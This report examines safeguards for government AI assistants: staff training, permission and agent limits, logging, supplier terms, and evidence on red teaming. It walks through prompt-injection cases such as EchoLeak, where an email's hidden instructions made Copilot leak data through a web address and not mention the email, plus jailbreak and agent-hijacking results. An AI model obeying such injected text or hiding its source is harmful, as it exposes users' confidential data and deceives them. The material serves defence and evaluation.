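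Agencies wanted Copilot because they expected it to save staff time, even after the time spent checking its output. For some tasks, though, users found Copilot "much more of a hassle" because its answers needed so much correction. One interviewee warned that an inexperienced person could waste a lot of time on a convincing but invented solution to a technical problem. Another imagined an officer with hundreds of public emails to answer each day who lets Copilot write and send the replies without reading them. Agencies would regard this as misuse, but a heavy workload could lead to it.

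Lamchek and Trieu therefore treat time as part of the safeguard. They say that agencies should not use the assistant as a reason to give overworked staff more to do, because people need time to exercise judgement. Their other recommendations for users include:

- More training as models improve, because people rely more on a tool that is usually right and become easier to mislead.
- Groups in which staff share what they have learned on the job, since abstract principles will not cover every situation.
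- Clearer guidance on marking AI content. A label that records how someone made a document can be general, but a label meant to stop a reader being misled has to suit that reader.
- A fair policy on who gets a licence, with training that helps less confident staff catch up.

Some interviewees also feared that staff would lose skills through lack of practice. One said that writing is a valuable way to shape your thoughts, and that automatic replies take it away. Lamchek and Trieu want future risk assessments to include research on such effects, though they admit it is unclear how agencies would do this.

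Lamchek and Trieu support training but think Australia relies too much on users. A government chatbot for the public cannot depend on citizens to check its answers, because people expect to trust their government. For such uses, they would put more duties on agencies and developers, such as moderating answers before the public sees them. They also favour audits of the supplier, the model and the finished application. Their study therefore supports training staff who draft and summarise more strongly than it supports making training the main safeguard on every tool.

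What the 14 interviewees close to the rollout said may differ from what they did, and the researchers chose most of the risks to discuss. Models have also improved since 2024. The finding about responsibility is probably less outdated than anything the interviewees said about accuracy, because agencies still rent finished products whose inner workings they cannot inspect.

### What training can teach

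Staff training can teach people which data they may put into each tool, how to check an output, how to recognise and report odd behaviour, and how to get more use from the tool. A course can teach one of these well and neglect the others.

Rules about data are probably the easiest to teach, because they are short and staff can look them up, but they need to name the tool. Australian staff could give Copilot internal information that they had to keep out of the free version of ChatGPT, so a blanket rule against putting sensitive files into AI would have been wrong for them. It would also be wrong to teach staff that an approved tool is safe for all data. GenAI.mil, for example, is cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, not for secret documents.

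Checking output is harder to teach, and telling staff to review it does not show them how. A useful exercise would have them open a cited document, make sure it is current, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. Staff should also learn not to ask an assistant for information they lack the knowledge to verify, which Lamchek and Trieu consider unsafe.

They also explain why searching with an assistant requires extra care. With an ordinary search engine, a person reads a list of results, chooses which to open and judges each one. An assistant does all of this and returns one answer, so the user has only one chance to notice a mistake.

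Odd behaviour is anything the task does not explain. For example, a summary might recommend approving a claim when the claimant's letter gives no grounds for it, or an agent might send an email nobody requested. Users may never see an injected instruction, but they may notice its effect. They need to know who to tell and what to record, such as the prompt, the answer and the time.

The Australian trial included a limited form of staff training. Risk managers warned users that Copilot might show them links to documents they should not be able to open, and set up a procedure for reporting and correcting such cases. Supporters of training can fairly argue that users see far more outputs than any test team, so they have more chances to notice strange ones.

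Lessons on getting more from the tool cover how to write prompts and which tasks to choose. Microsoft designed the user training for the Australian trial, which covered prompting as well as ethical use. Prompting lessons can help with safety, because a clearer request may get a more relevant answer. But people who find a tool more useful will probably use it more often, so the total number of errors can rise even if each answer is more likely to be right. Microsoft also sells the licences, so it has a reason to encourage use.

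### What the courses contain

Australia's standard government course on AI takes about 20 to 30 minutes, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for staff training on AI*. The agency, which advises the federal government on technology, designed the course for all staff, whatever their experience. The guidance lists eight learning outcomes but does not give the time for each. An equal split would allow roughly three minutes per outcome.

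The US Marine Corps has a longer course, which takes 45 minutes online. Military Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Corps ordered all Marines, including reservists, to complete it by the end of the year. The course consists of interviews with experts about policy and operational uses. A spokesman, Major Hector Infante, said it would promote awareness of AI rather than technical expertise. Intermediate and advanced courses are in development. The Corps encourages its civilian staff to take the basic course but does not require it.

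The table compares the Australian learning outcomes with Infante's description of the Marine course, which may include topics that he did not mention.

| Aim | Australian standard course (20–30 minutes) | Marine Corps course (45 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool may receive which data | One outcome, on managing classified, personal and sensitive information | Not named; may come under "responsible use" |
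| How to check an output | Half of one outcome, with accuracy and bias also part of another | Not named; may come under "responsible use" |
| How to recognise and report odd behaviour | No outcome | Not named |
| How to get more use from the tool | Half of one outcome, on writing clear prompts | Practical application, and how AI can support decisions and the mission |
| Background and ethics | About six outcomes, including types of AI, how generative AI works and staying accountable | Key AI concepts |

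The Marine course seems to promote adoption more than defence. The Corps wants to familiarise Marines with the kinds of tools on GenAI.mil, and Infante said the course would focus on how AI can help them make decisions and carry out their mission. The Australian course focuses more on responsible use, and only half of one outcome is about getting better results. But neither description mentions prompt injection or explains how to report a problem.

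The officials behind this training openly want people to use AI. The Australian Government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) aims to enable "accelerated and sustainable adoption". The US House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* lists the new AI content in military cybersecurity training under the heading of accelerating safe AI adoption.

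Promoting the approved tool can also protect data. A personnel officer who knows how to shorten a file with the agency's own assistant has less reason to paste it into a free chatbot. But this addresses only one kind of failure, and staff who can write good prompts still need to know what to do when an answer quotes a restricted file.

Australian agencies could fill that gap themselves, because the guidance lets them modify the course. Adding topics takes staff time, and five more minutes for each of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users would add up to about 140,000 hours. A lesson on reporting still seems worth the time, since it could be as short as a contact address and an example of what to send.

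### What the rules require

Since 15 December 2025, Australian policy has required most federal departments and agencies to train all staff, whatever their role. The Digital Transformation Agency's earlier guidance only strongly recommended training. Staff have 12 months to complete the training, according to ACS (2025), the professional body for Australian technology workers. If that period began when the policy took effect, it ends on 15 December 2026. Agencies must consider annual refreshers but do not have to provide them.

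The APS Academy, the public service's training body, notes that the policy also sets requirements for safety reporting and incident management. The standard course has no learning outcome on reporting, so an agency could have a proper reporting system that its ordinary users never learned about. Officials are supposed to monitor completion rates for the course, but those rates would not reveal this problem.

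The European Union's AI Act places a basic training duty on "deployers", meaning organisations that use AI systems under their own authority. The definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes public authorities, so a benefits office has the same duty as a private company. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army's planning assistant would normally fall outside it.

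The duty is in Article 4, which covers "AI literacy", the skills and knowledge people need to use AI well. The original text, the European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), required organisations to take measures to ensure "to their best extent" that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Organisations also had to consider what staff already knew and the people on whom the system would be used.

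The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and put an extra burden on smaller companies in particular. It also says the European Commission and national governments should help by offering training and information.

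AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes the change and says that organisations no longer have to guarantee that each person has a certain level of competence. The old rule did not require a guarantee either, since organisations only had to act "to their best extent". But it did name a result, a sufficient level of literacy, and an inspector could ask whether an organisation had seriously tried to reach it. The new wording requires supportive measures, and a short online course might be enough. The burden on small companies is also a weak reason to relax the rule for a large ministry, which can more easily afford to train its staff.

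The US Congress put two training duties on the Pentagon in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The broader duty comes from *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), which gave the department 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a cybersecurity policy for AI. The policy must address threats such as data leakage, prompt injection and jailbreaks, and set training requirements that prepare personnel to identify and reduce weaknesses specific to AI.

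Section 1512 also required the department to report to Congress by 31 August on how well its AI security practices work and on the risks from unauthorised AI software. It is unclear whether the department met either deadline.

The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025) requires the department to revise its general mandatory cybersecurity training for service members and civilian employees by 18 December 2026 to include the particular security challenges of AI. The provision is a single sentence and sets no minimum length or list of topics for the training. It does not mention contractors, who can also use GenAI.mil. Because the provision concerns cybersecurity, the department could comply without teaching anyone to check whether a cited audit exists.

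The department does not appear to have announced a revised course by early December, about two weeks before its deadline. It had announced a narrower change on 17 November, when Mark Gorak, an official in the chief information officer's office, said that AI would become a fundamental training requirement for all cybersecurity roles. *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he put this workforce at about 240,000, which is 8% of the 3 million people to whom the department opened GenAI.mil. Section 1515 requires training for ordinary staff as well.

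Even a good revision may take years to reach many soldiers. In February 2026 the Army cut its mandatory online cybersecurity course from once a year to once every five years, according to DefenseScoop's *Commanders now responsible for cybersecurity training after Army cuts online course requirement* (2026). A soldier who took the old course in January 2026 might not see the new AI content until 2031, unless a commander orders extra training.

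The Army said that the yearly course had produced no better security than less burdensome ways of raising awareness. It now expects commanders to train their units for the threats they face. This approach could suit AI well, since an office that uses agents needs different lessons from one that only summarises documents, but it also depends on each commander's interest. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral who works on cyber policy, told DefenseScoop that units already focused on cyber may welcome the freedom, but he expects infantry and armour units to spend any spare training time on their main mission.

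## The case for limiting damage through cyber hygiene

Red teams miss some failures, and trained staff sometimes accept a bad answer. Supporters of cyber hygiene expect both and would build the system so that neither can do much harm. In the benefits office, testers might not discover that the assistant follows instructions hidden in a claimant's letter, and the caseworker might not notice when it does. The damage would then depend on which files the assistant can open and whether it can send anything outside the office. If it can open only that claimant's file and cannot send email, the worst outcome is probably a misleading summary.

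These limits work even when nobody has predicted the failure. An assistant without access to fraud files cannot disclose them during an attack, in reply to a vague question or after a change to a new version of the model. Agencies also already know how to do much of this work. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes AI security as closely tied to the security of the computer systems AI runs on, and recommends managing the risks with methods similar to those used for other software.

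Cyber hygiene does little about wrong answers, however. An assistant with perfectly set permissions can still give a claimant the wrong appeal deadline.

### EchoLeak, an attack that users could not see

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in the Australian trial. Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported the flaw privately to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June, under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the attack from public information.

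An outside attacker sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary business. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, it retrieved the email along with internal files. The model followed instructions in the email and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software then contacted that address automatically, sending the details to the attacker.

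Microsoft had safeguards against each step. One filter scanned for injected instructions, but the email's ordinary wording got past it. Another removed outside links from answers, but it missed some formats. A third restricted which websites the software could contact, but the permitted list included a Microsoft service that could pass the request on.

The employee only had to use Copilot as their employer intended, without clicking a link, opening an attachment or approving anything. GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, lists the user interaction required as "none". The email included an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer gave no hint of the source of the problem. At most, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

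Users had a better chance of stopping an attack that relied on an earlier Copilot flaw. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes this attack, found in February 2024, which also began with an email but needed the user to click a link. The paper adds that the data in the link was invisible to the user, so a careful employee would have had to distrust the link itself to avoid the attack.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while NIST's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Microsoft's score was higher because the company assumed that the flaw could affect systems beyond Copilot and let an attacker alter some data. Neither score measures actual harm. EchoLeak showed that this kind of theft was possible, but Microsoft reported no evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

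Reddy and Gujral say the attack would have failed if Copilot had never used email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. But in their table of defences, they mark this measure as failing to stop the automatic leak. The argument in the text is more convincing, because the model cannot follow instructions in an email it never receives. Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, so their ratings of defences are theoretical.

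### Approved tools and file permissions

An agency can give staff an approved assistant and block public chatbots on its network and work devices. This stops the personnel officer from pasting a grievance file into a free chatbot at work, but not from typing the same details into a personal phone. A list of blocked sites will also always miss some new ones. Allowing only approved sites is stricter, but it creates more work for whoever reviews requests for exceptions.

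The approved assistant can still expose internal files that someone left accessible by mistake. In their summary of risks, Lamchek and Trieu list the remedy for this oversharing as "unknown", although the Australian agencies did look for such files during testing.

An agency should therefore correct permissions before it turns on the search. It could start with folders that the whole department can open and ask each folder's owner who needs access. Personnel, payroll and investigation files should come first. The search can leave out any folder that nobody has checked, so the agency can launch it before checking every old drive.

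This would keep the draft redundancy list away from the clerk asking about travel budgets. It would not stop an assistant from producing a sensitive forecast by combining several documents the user is allowed to read, or stop an employee from misusing files they are authorised to read. Permissions also go out of date as people change jobs, so the agency has to repeat the check.

Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, warn that language models and agents may have access to data or tools that their users normally lack. If the assistant searches through an account that can open everything, a junior caseworker can reach the fraud files by asking for them. Searching with the caseworker's own permissions avoids this.

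### Limits on agents

Least privilege matters more for an agent because it can change things. An agent that clears duplicates from a shared folder needs access to that folder and no others. It could also move files to a recovery area for 30 days instead of deleting them, so that staff could restore the only signed copy of a contract if the agent removed it by mistake.

Megas and colleagues recommend giving each AI system its own traceable identity and credentials, and they give this the highest of their three priority levels for securing AI. If an agent uses a clerk's account to delete files, the log records only that the clerk deleted them. If the agent has its own identity, the security team can see what it did and suspend it without locking the clerk out.

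On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, published voluntary practices for incidents involving AI agents. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include least privilege, a short list of permitted network connections that all pass through a monitored gateway, and ways to stop an agent quickly. Organisations should also expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they can also apply to agencies that use agents.

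AI agents make old mistakes in permissions more serious. A clerk may have access to a folder by mistake for years without noticing, while an agent that cannot finish its task may try every folder it can reach.

Requiring human approval for some actions also limits damage. An agent might be free to read and draft but need a person's consent to send a message outside the agency, delete a record or make a payment. This can stop an agent that has misunderstood its instructions, as long as the person understands the request. It does not prevent harm from actions that need no approval.

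### Separating untrusted text from the power to act

Removing any one part of the "lethal trifecta" that Wallich described makes data theft much harder. The benefits office has to read claimants' letters, so it should concentrate on limiting the assistant's access to private data and its ability to take actions such as sending email.

Reddy and Gujral suggest sorting sources by how much the agency trusts them and drawing each answer from sources at only one level of trust. The assistant would use internal sources by default and include outside material only when the user asks for it. In the benefits office, one part of the system could summarise a letter without being able to search files or send email. The caseworker would then look up the claimant's file in a separate request. The software must not carry the letter or its summary into that request, because either could contain the hidden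 instructions.

A simpler method is to put labels around outside text and tell the model not to follow instructions inside them. Reddy and Gujral also recommend this, but it works only if the model follows that instruction. Ordinary software that blocks the model's access to files and email is a much stronger barrier, because the block stays in place even if the model misreads a letter.

Separation protects the files but not the summary, so the caseworker still needs to read the original letter before making a decision. The summary was meant to save some of that reading.

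### Detecting data as it leaves

Data-loss prevention software scans outgoing messages and uploads for signs of sensitive information, such as identity numbers, classification markings or phrases from protected files. It can stop an employee from accidentally uploading a marked document to a public chatbot. It is less likely to catch a paraphrase, an unmarked draft or information that an attacker has encoded.

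The software also has to be in the right place. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a flaw in a ChatGPT research tool that could let data leave from the supplier's servers, and notes that an organisation's own monitoring might not detect it there.

Agencies would also benefit from restricting what an answer can contain and which sites the user's software may contact when displaying it. An assistant that summarises letters has little need to load images from the web. Removing them would block one route for leaking data even if the detection software misses it, but EchoLeak showed that an agency also has to check what each permitted site can do.

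### Keeping useful logs

A log of an AI tool should record the prompt, the files the search retrieved, the answer, any actions the tool took, the account used and the model version. A log of only the prompt and answer would have been little help in investigating EchoLeak, because the answer did not mention the attacker's email, which a list of retrieved files would have included.

Logs help the security team work out what an attacker accessed, though they do not prevent the first leak. When an account suddenly retrieves hundreds of personnel files, for example, an automatic alert can limit further damage, but someone has to respond to it. The logs will also contain sensitive questions and answers, so they need their own access limits and a deletion date that complies with records law.

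Megas and colleagues advise organisations to record changes to an AI system's software, settings and training data. They say it can be impossible to predict what even a small change will do without making it and testing the result. An agency that knows when the model changed can at least check whether a new problem began on the same day.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how its guidance on logging should change for AI. Participants at the workshop behind the plan said responders need useful evidence and clear responsibilities among suppliers. An agency should settle what evidence it will get and who is responsible for what before it signs a contract, because the supplier may hold the only record of what its servers did.

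### Patching and supplier terms

Agencies still have to patch the software they run themselves, including browsers and the programs that connect an assistant to internal files. Patching fixes known vulnerabilities, such as the one Microsoft's red team found in an outdated video component. It does not correct bad permissions, and it cannot remove a model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads.

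When an agency rents an assistant, the supplier does much of the patching. Customers did not need to do anything to receive the EchoLeak fix, and Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* says the same about the fix for a later flaw. This is convenient and protects agencies that are slow to install updates. But the full EchoLeak fix came roughly four months after the flaw was privately reported, and customers who did not know about it could not decide to switch off the affected feature in the meantime.

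A contract can make up for some of this lack of control. It should specify how quickly the supplier must fix serious flaws, when it must warn the agency about flaws and model changes, which logs it will provide, and what it may do with the agency's data. These terms will not stop an attack, but they give the agency information and obligations it can enforce.

Congress has told the Pentagon to put AI security requirements into its contracts. The law, available as an unofficial copy in AGORA's AI policy database (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025), applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. The security framework behind the requirements must include insider threats, tampering, exposed data, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The department must also weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development and deployment, so suppliers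 will have a legal basis for arguing against burdensome rules.

### The unfinished US guidance

NIST has two projects that could give agencies a common set of measures, but neither is complete. One is a series of control overlays, each of which adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy measures, to a particular kind of system. NIST plans overlays for five uses, including generative assistants, single agents and groups of agents.

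NIST originally aimed to publish the first draft of its control overlays early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. By 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed only a concept paper and an outline. The outline, which NIST (2026) released for discussion in January, covers predictive AI, such as software that scores credit applications, so it is not much help to an agency setting up an office assistant.

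The other project is the Cyber AI Profile by Megas and colleagues, which NIST has since renamed the Cyber SI Profile to follow the new federal terminology. It applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. The public could comment on the preliminary draft until 30 January 2026, and NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still lists the project as "Reviewing Comments" and shows no later draft.

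Many entries in the preliminary draft say only that standard cybersecurity practices apply, which is a good reason for agencies to start with permissions, accounts and patching now. These entries are less useful to a small agency that does not know how to apply a standard practice to an AI agent that reads email.

### Objections and replies

Critics say blocking public chatbots drives staff to use them where the agency cannot see. A personal phone bypasses the office network, and an employee who has broken a rule may be reluctant to report a mistake. The Joint Research Centre found that civil servants often experiment outside official channels, which makes this a serious concern, although its interviews did not measure whether blocks increase such use.

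Supporters reply that a block should come with a good alternative. Australian staff lost little capability by moving from ChatGPT to Copilot because, as Lamchek and Trieu note, the two used the same underlying models at the time. The message on a blocked page could link to the approved tool and explain how to request a missing feature. This depends on the approved tool staying good. If it falls a year behind the free ones, staff will again have a reason to use their phones.

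Tight permissions can also make an assistant less useful. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that keeping outside messages away from Copilot may cause it to miss relevant information. An assistant in a benefits office may be most useful for comparing a claimant's letter with the case file, which strict separation would prevent.

The office could make a narrow exception for this task, letting the assistant read one letter and that claimant's file but not open other cases, use the web or send email. An injected instruction could still distort the comparison, but an attacker would have little to steal and no obvious way to get it out. Setting up such exceptions takes skilled staff time, so an agency should probably reserve them for common tasks. For rare ones, the caseworker can compare the documents by hand.

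The objection to human approval is harder to answer. If an agent asks a clerk to approve 100 actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, checking them all takes 50 minutes a day. A busy clerk will soon start clicking "approve" without reading, but the log will still show that a person agreed to every action.

Supporters would have the agent ask for approval less often. It could file documents and prepare drafts freely within its own folder, because those steps are easy to undo, and ask only before it sends information outside or makes a permanent change. If that leaves five requests a day, checking them takes two and a half minutes. Each request should show the recipient, the attachments and the exact change, since the agent's own summary could repeat its mistake.

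Even a careful clerk may approve a harmful action that looks normal, such as sending a file to a plausible address supplied by an attacker. For the most sensitive data, it is safer to give the agent no way to send it, though someone will then have to send legitimate files by hand.

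## Whether red teaming makes deployed systems safer

Red teaming makes a system safer only if someone fixes the failures it finds and the fixes also stop attacks the team never tried. Red teams clearly find failures, but much less is public about whether anyone fixes them. Defended systems have mostly done badly when testers designed new attacks for them.

### What a clean result proves

Skilled red teams nearly always find vulnerabilities. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports finding universal jailbreaks (techniques that work across a range of harmful requests) in every system it tested. A test that finds no vulnerabilities is harder to interpret than one that finds some.

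If an assistant follows a hidden instruction in 1% of the letters that contain one, and each attempt is independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 attempts is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 attempts without a failure, the agency can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts without a failure, so testers would need about 30,000 such attempts to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

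Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on the kind of failure and how often people use the tool. At that rate, a benefits office that drafts 3,000 letters a month would produce about 30 with the wrong appeal deadline.

The calculation also holds only if the attempts are a fair sample of what the assistant will face. Testers who try 300 versions of the same idea learn little about other ideas. Attackers are a bigger problem, because they look for wording that works and then reuse it. If only one wording in 100,000 gets past the assistant, a random sample of 300 will miss it 99.7% of the time, but an attacker who finds it can put it in every letter.

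Red teaming may also miss dangerous behaviour if testers stop too early. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes AISI staff asking a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but gave them after a program had sent it thousands of questions and prompts.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, has published figures on how much skill matters in jailbreaking. It combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and ran 1,500 combinations against each of four models, asking for help with cyberattacks and several kinds of weapon. A program assembled 1,000 of the combinations at random, and experts guided the other 500. FAR.AI counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field.

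On xAI's Grok 4.5, the random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks. The totals in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) imply that the experts' combinations produced another 385. If each combination counts only once, the success rate was about 6% for random search and 77% for experts.

The same search found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in GPT-5.6 during every round of testing up to its launch, some within hours, according to Penligent, a security vendor that summarised OpenAI's account.

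Both results could be right, because AISI's testers had extensive access that ordinary users lack, while FAR.AI used only public techniques. OpenAI published its account on 9 July 2026 and FAR.AI published its results on 29 July, so OpenAI may also have fixed some weaknesses in between. FAR.AI's clean result shows only that a large set of known attacks failed, not that the model is secure. FAR.AI describes the standard it published with the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

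That floor is still useful. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break, while spending over $14,200 on each of the other two models did not break either. Someone trying to cheat a benefits office is unlikely to spend that much, though a foreign intelligence service might. But the test covered only requests for dangerous help, so an agency cannot use it to judge how an assistant handles instructions hidden in a letter.

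A team can also find many failures but miss the important ones. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, studied six exercises, most run by AI companies. Crowds with limited time tended to focus on harms that were easy to produce, which could leave more complex ones untested. An agency that judges a red team by how many failures it finds would encourage the same behaviour.

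### Whether anyone fixes the failures

No public report of a government red teaming exercise appears to give the share of findings that were fixed, or the share of fixes that passed a retest. The public accounts of the US military medicine pilot and Singapore's challenges give the number of problems testers found. Agencies may keep figures on fixes internally, but outsiders cannot check them.

Companies do not publish much either. Feffer and colleagues found no standard for reporting red-teaming results, and the organisers had published examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) say red teaming is "merely a performative exercise" unless organisations track each problem, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has not caused new problems.

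AISI's work with OpenAI shows outsiders part of what happens after a red team finds a flaw. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said in a story carried by The Indian Express that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version, according to The Decoder. Outsiders therefore do not know whether the updates worked.

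For its next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, adds protections and retests them. It also searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using over 700,000 hours of computing time, equivalent to running one standard AI chip for about 80 years. OpenAI describes a serious process, but a buyer would also want to know how many of the reported jailbreaks still worked after the protections were added.

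Retesting is difficult because the same attack does not work every time. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran successful attacks on the models they had originally fooled. On the Claude and GPT models, up to half of the attacks failed when repeated. A single failed retest is therefore weak evidence of a fix. Several failures in a row are stronger evidence, because an attack that still works half the time would fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time.

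Fixes to access permissions are much easier to check than fixes to the model itself. After an office corrects the permissions on its fraud folder, it can log in as a junior caseworker and try to open a file, and it needs no statistics to interpret the result. Fixes to the model are less certain, and an agency that rents the model usually has to rely on the supplier's assurance that they work. A government red team is therefore probably most useful when it finds faults in the parts of a deployment that the agency controls.

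### How defended systems cope with new attacks

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a NIST centre that tests AI models, studied agent hijacking. In this kind of attack, an injected instruction makes an agent do something harmful. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 and updated that December, describes tests on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The October 2024 version of the model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor.

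Staff from CAISI and AISI then developed attacks specifically for the new version, using some tasks in a simulated office to design them and holding back others to test them. The best older attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging settings, so real attackers might not need to know much about the agency they target.

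An agency that had tested the updated model only with old attacks would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about seven. The model is now two years old, so the 81% figure should not be applied to current ones, but an agency could still make the mistake of testing only with old attacks on any model.

CAISI also repeated attacks, because real attackers can often try more than once. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. If the tasks had been equally difficult and the attempts independent, at least one of 25 would almost always have succeeded. The 80% rate suggests that some tasks remained difficult however often the testers tried.

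CAISI recommends reporting the results for each task as well as the average. Getting an agent to send a harmless email matters less than getting it to run a malicious program, which worked often and could lead to further attacks. Getting it to steal and delete a user's files worked less often but would do a great deal of damage. An official deciding whether to give an agent access to email needs to see these differences, which an average hides.

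In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues, many of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, thought the original tests were too easy because they used fixed lists of old attacks or automated searches not adapted to the defence.

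"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one, and these succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. It also reports a competition in which over 500 participants beat every defence they faced. Two of the defences try to keep the model focused on the user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the outside text. Against these two, standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adapted attacks over 95% of the time. This is a serious problem for any agency that relies on labels to stop an assistant from following instructions in a letter.

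Nasr and colleagues tested each defence separately. They gave the attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether someone could break each defence, not how many resources that would take. A defence that fails this test may still discourage someone with little time or money, but it should not be the reason for letting an assistant read confidential files.

Two public competitions tested AI agents on a much larger scale. Gray Swan AI, an AI security company, ran them with AISI and several leading developers. Participants won prizes for successful attacks in simulated settings. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first competition, held in March and April 2025, and Dziemian and colleagues analysed the second.

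| | Competition reported in 2025 | Competition reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes divided by attempts | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |
| Published success rates | 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for injected instructions | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |

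The two competitions do not show whether agents became safer, although the published rates may look like a large improvement. The scenarios changed, and so did the way the organisers calculated the rates. They divided successes by user sessions in 2025, which could include several attempts, and by attempts in 2026. In most 2026 scenarios, an attack also had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer to count as a success.

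The 2025 and 2026 red-teaming exercises show that every model tested could fail. In 2025, the organisers reran some of the best attacks. One attempt per task succeeded on 20% to 60% of tasks, depending on the model, and ten attempts succeeded on nearly all tasks for most models. In 2026, even the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, failed in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37.

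Participants also kept succeeding at a fairly steady rate throughout the second competition. If there had been only a few weaknesses to find, new successes should have become rarer. This is another reason to doubt the result when a short exercise finds no weaknesses, since it may have ended before the testers ran out of ideas.

Many attacks worked on more than one model. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. Government platforms such as GenAI.mil offer models from several suppliers, but switching to another supplier's model after an attack may not help if both models share the weakness.

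But attackers in the competition had some unrealistic advantages. They could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A claimant writing to a benefits office would know much less. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, and warn against reading them as the rates an agency would see in practice.

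One sign of progress is that AISI's red team, which once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, later needed several hours, according to Computer Weekly. The improvement is uneven, as AISI says the expert time required is rising for certain models and categories of request. Several hours of work would stop an employee who is casually experimenting, but a professional attacker could do it in less than a working day.

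Newer models may also resist injected instructions better. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their selection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that difference may come from the selection, which included attacks that had already worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but none chosen because they worked on Gemini 3 Pro.

Red teaming probably contributed to these gains. The organisers give developers the attacks on their own models to use in training if they choose. But developers also changed their training in other ways, and no published test separates the effects. Red teaming benefits buyers more directly. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that models differed sharply and that comparisons can help users judge the risks of models they might adopt.

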